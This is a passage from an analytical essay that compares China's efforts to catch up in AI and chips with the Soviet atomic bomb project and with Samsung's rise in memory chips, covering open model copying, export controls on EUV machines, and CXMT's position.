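Copying an AI model is easier than copying any of these earlier products. Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union the design of a bomb but not the plutonium, whereas a follower that downloads an open model gets the finished product. This helps explain why AI followers are months behind, not years as in the earlier races.

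Proof that a technology is possible matters in both nuclear weapons and AI. The Soviet atomic bomb project was small until Hiroshima. A source told AI Under Heaven that without the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now, and that the company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

The comparison with chips is much closer. Huawei's reserves of foreign processor dies and memory are, like the German uranium, a one-time supply that saves time and then runs out. But China can't find more by prospecting, as the Soviets did, because each new chip has to come from a factory that can make it.

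Those factories also lack things that Samsung could order. China cannot buy ASML's EUV machines or advanced high-bandwidth memory. Graylin lists chip design software and chemicals among the other things that American controls now affect. It also seems very unlikely that a leading memory maker would license its newest design to a Chinese rival, as Micron did to Samsung.

In other ways China is far better placed than the Soviet Union was. It can still import older lithography machines, its chipmakers compete for commercial customers, and CXMT is profitable. These conditions are closer to Korea's. But CXMT currently has no slump to exploit, because the memory shortage is bringing its competitors large profits too.

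CEIAS estimates that CXMT is about as far behind the leaders as Samsung was in 1983. Samsung took about nine years to catch up, and it could buy every machine it wanted. CXMT is also chasing Samsung and SK Hynix, which rose by investing through slumps and are less likely than the Japanese leaders before them to give up ground in the next slump.
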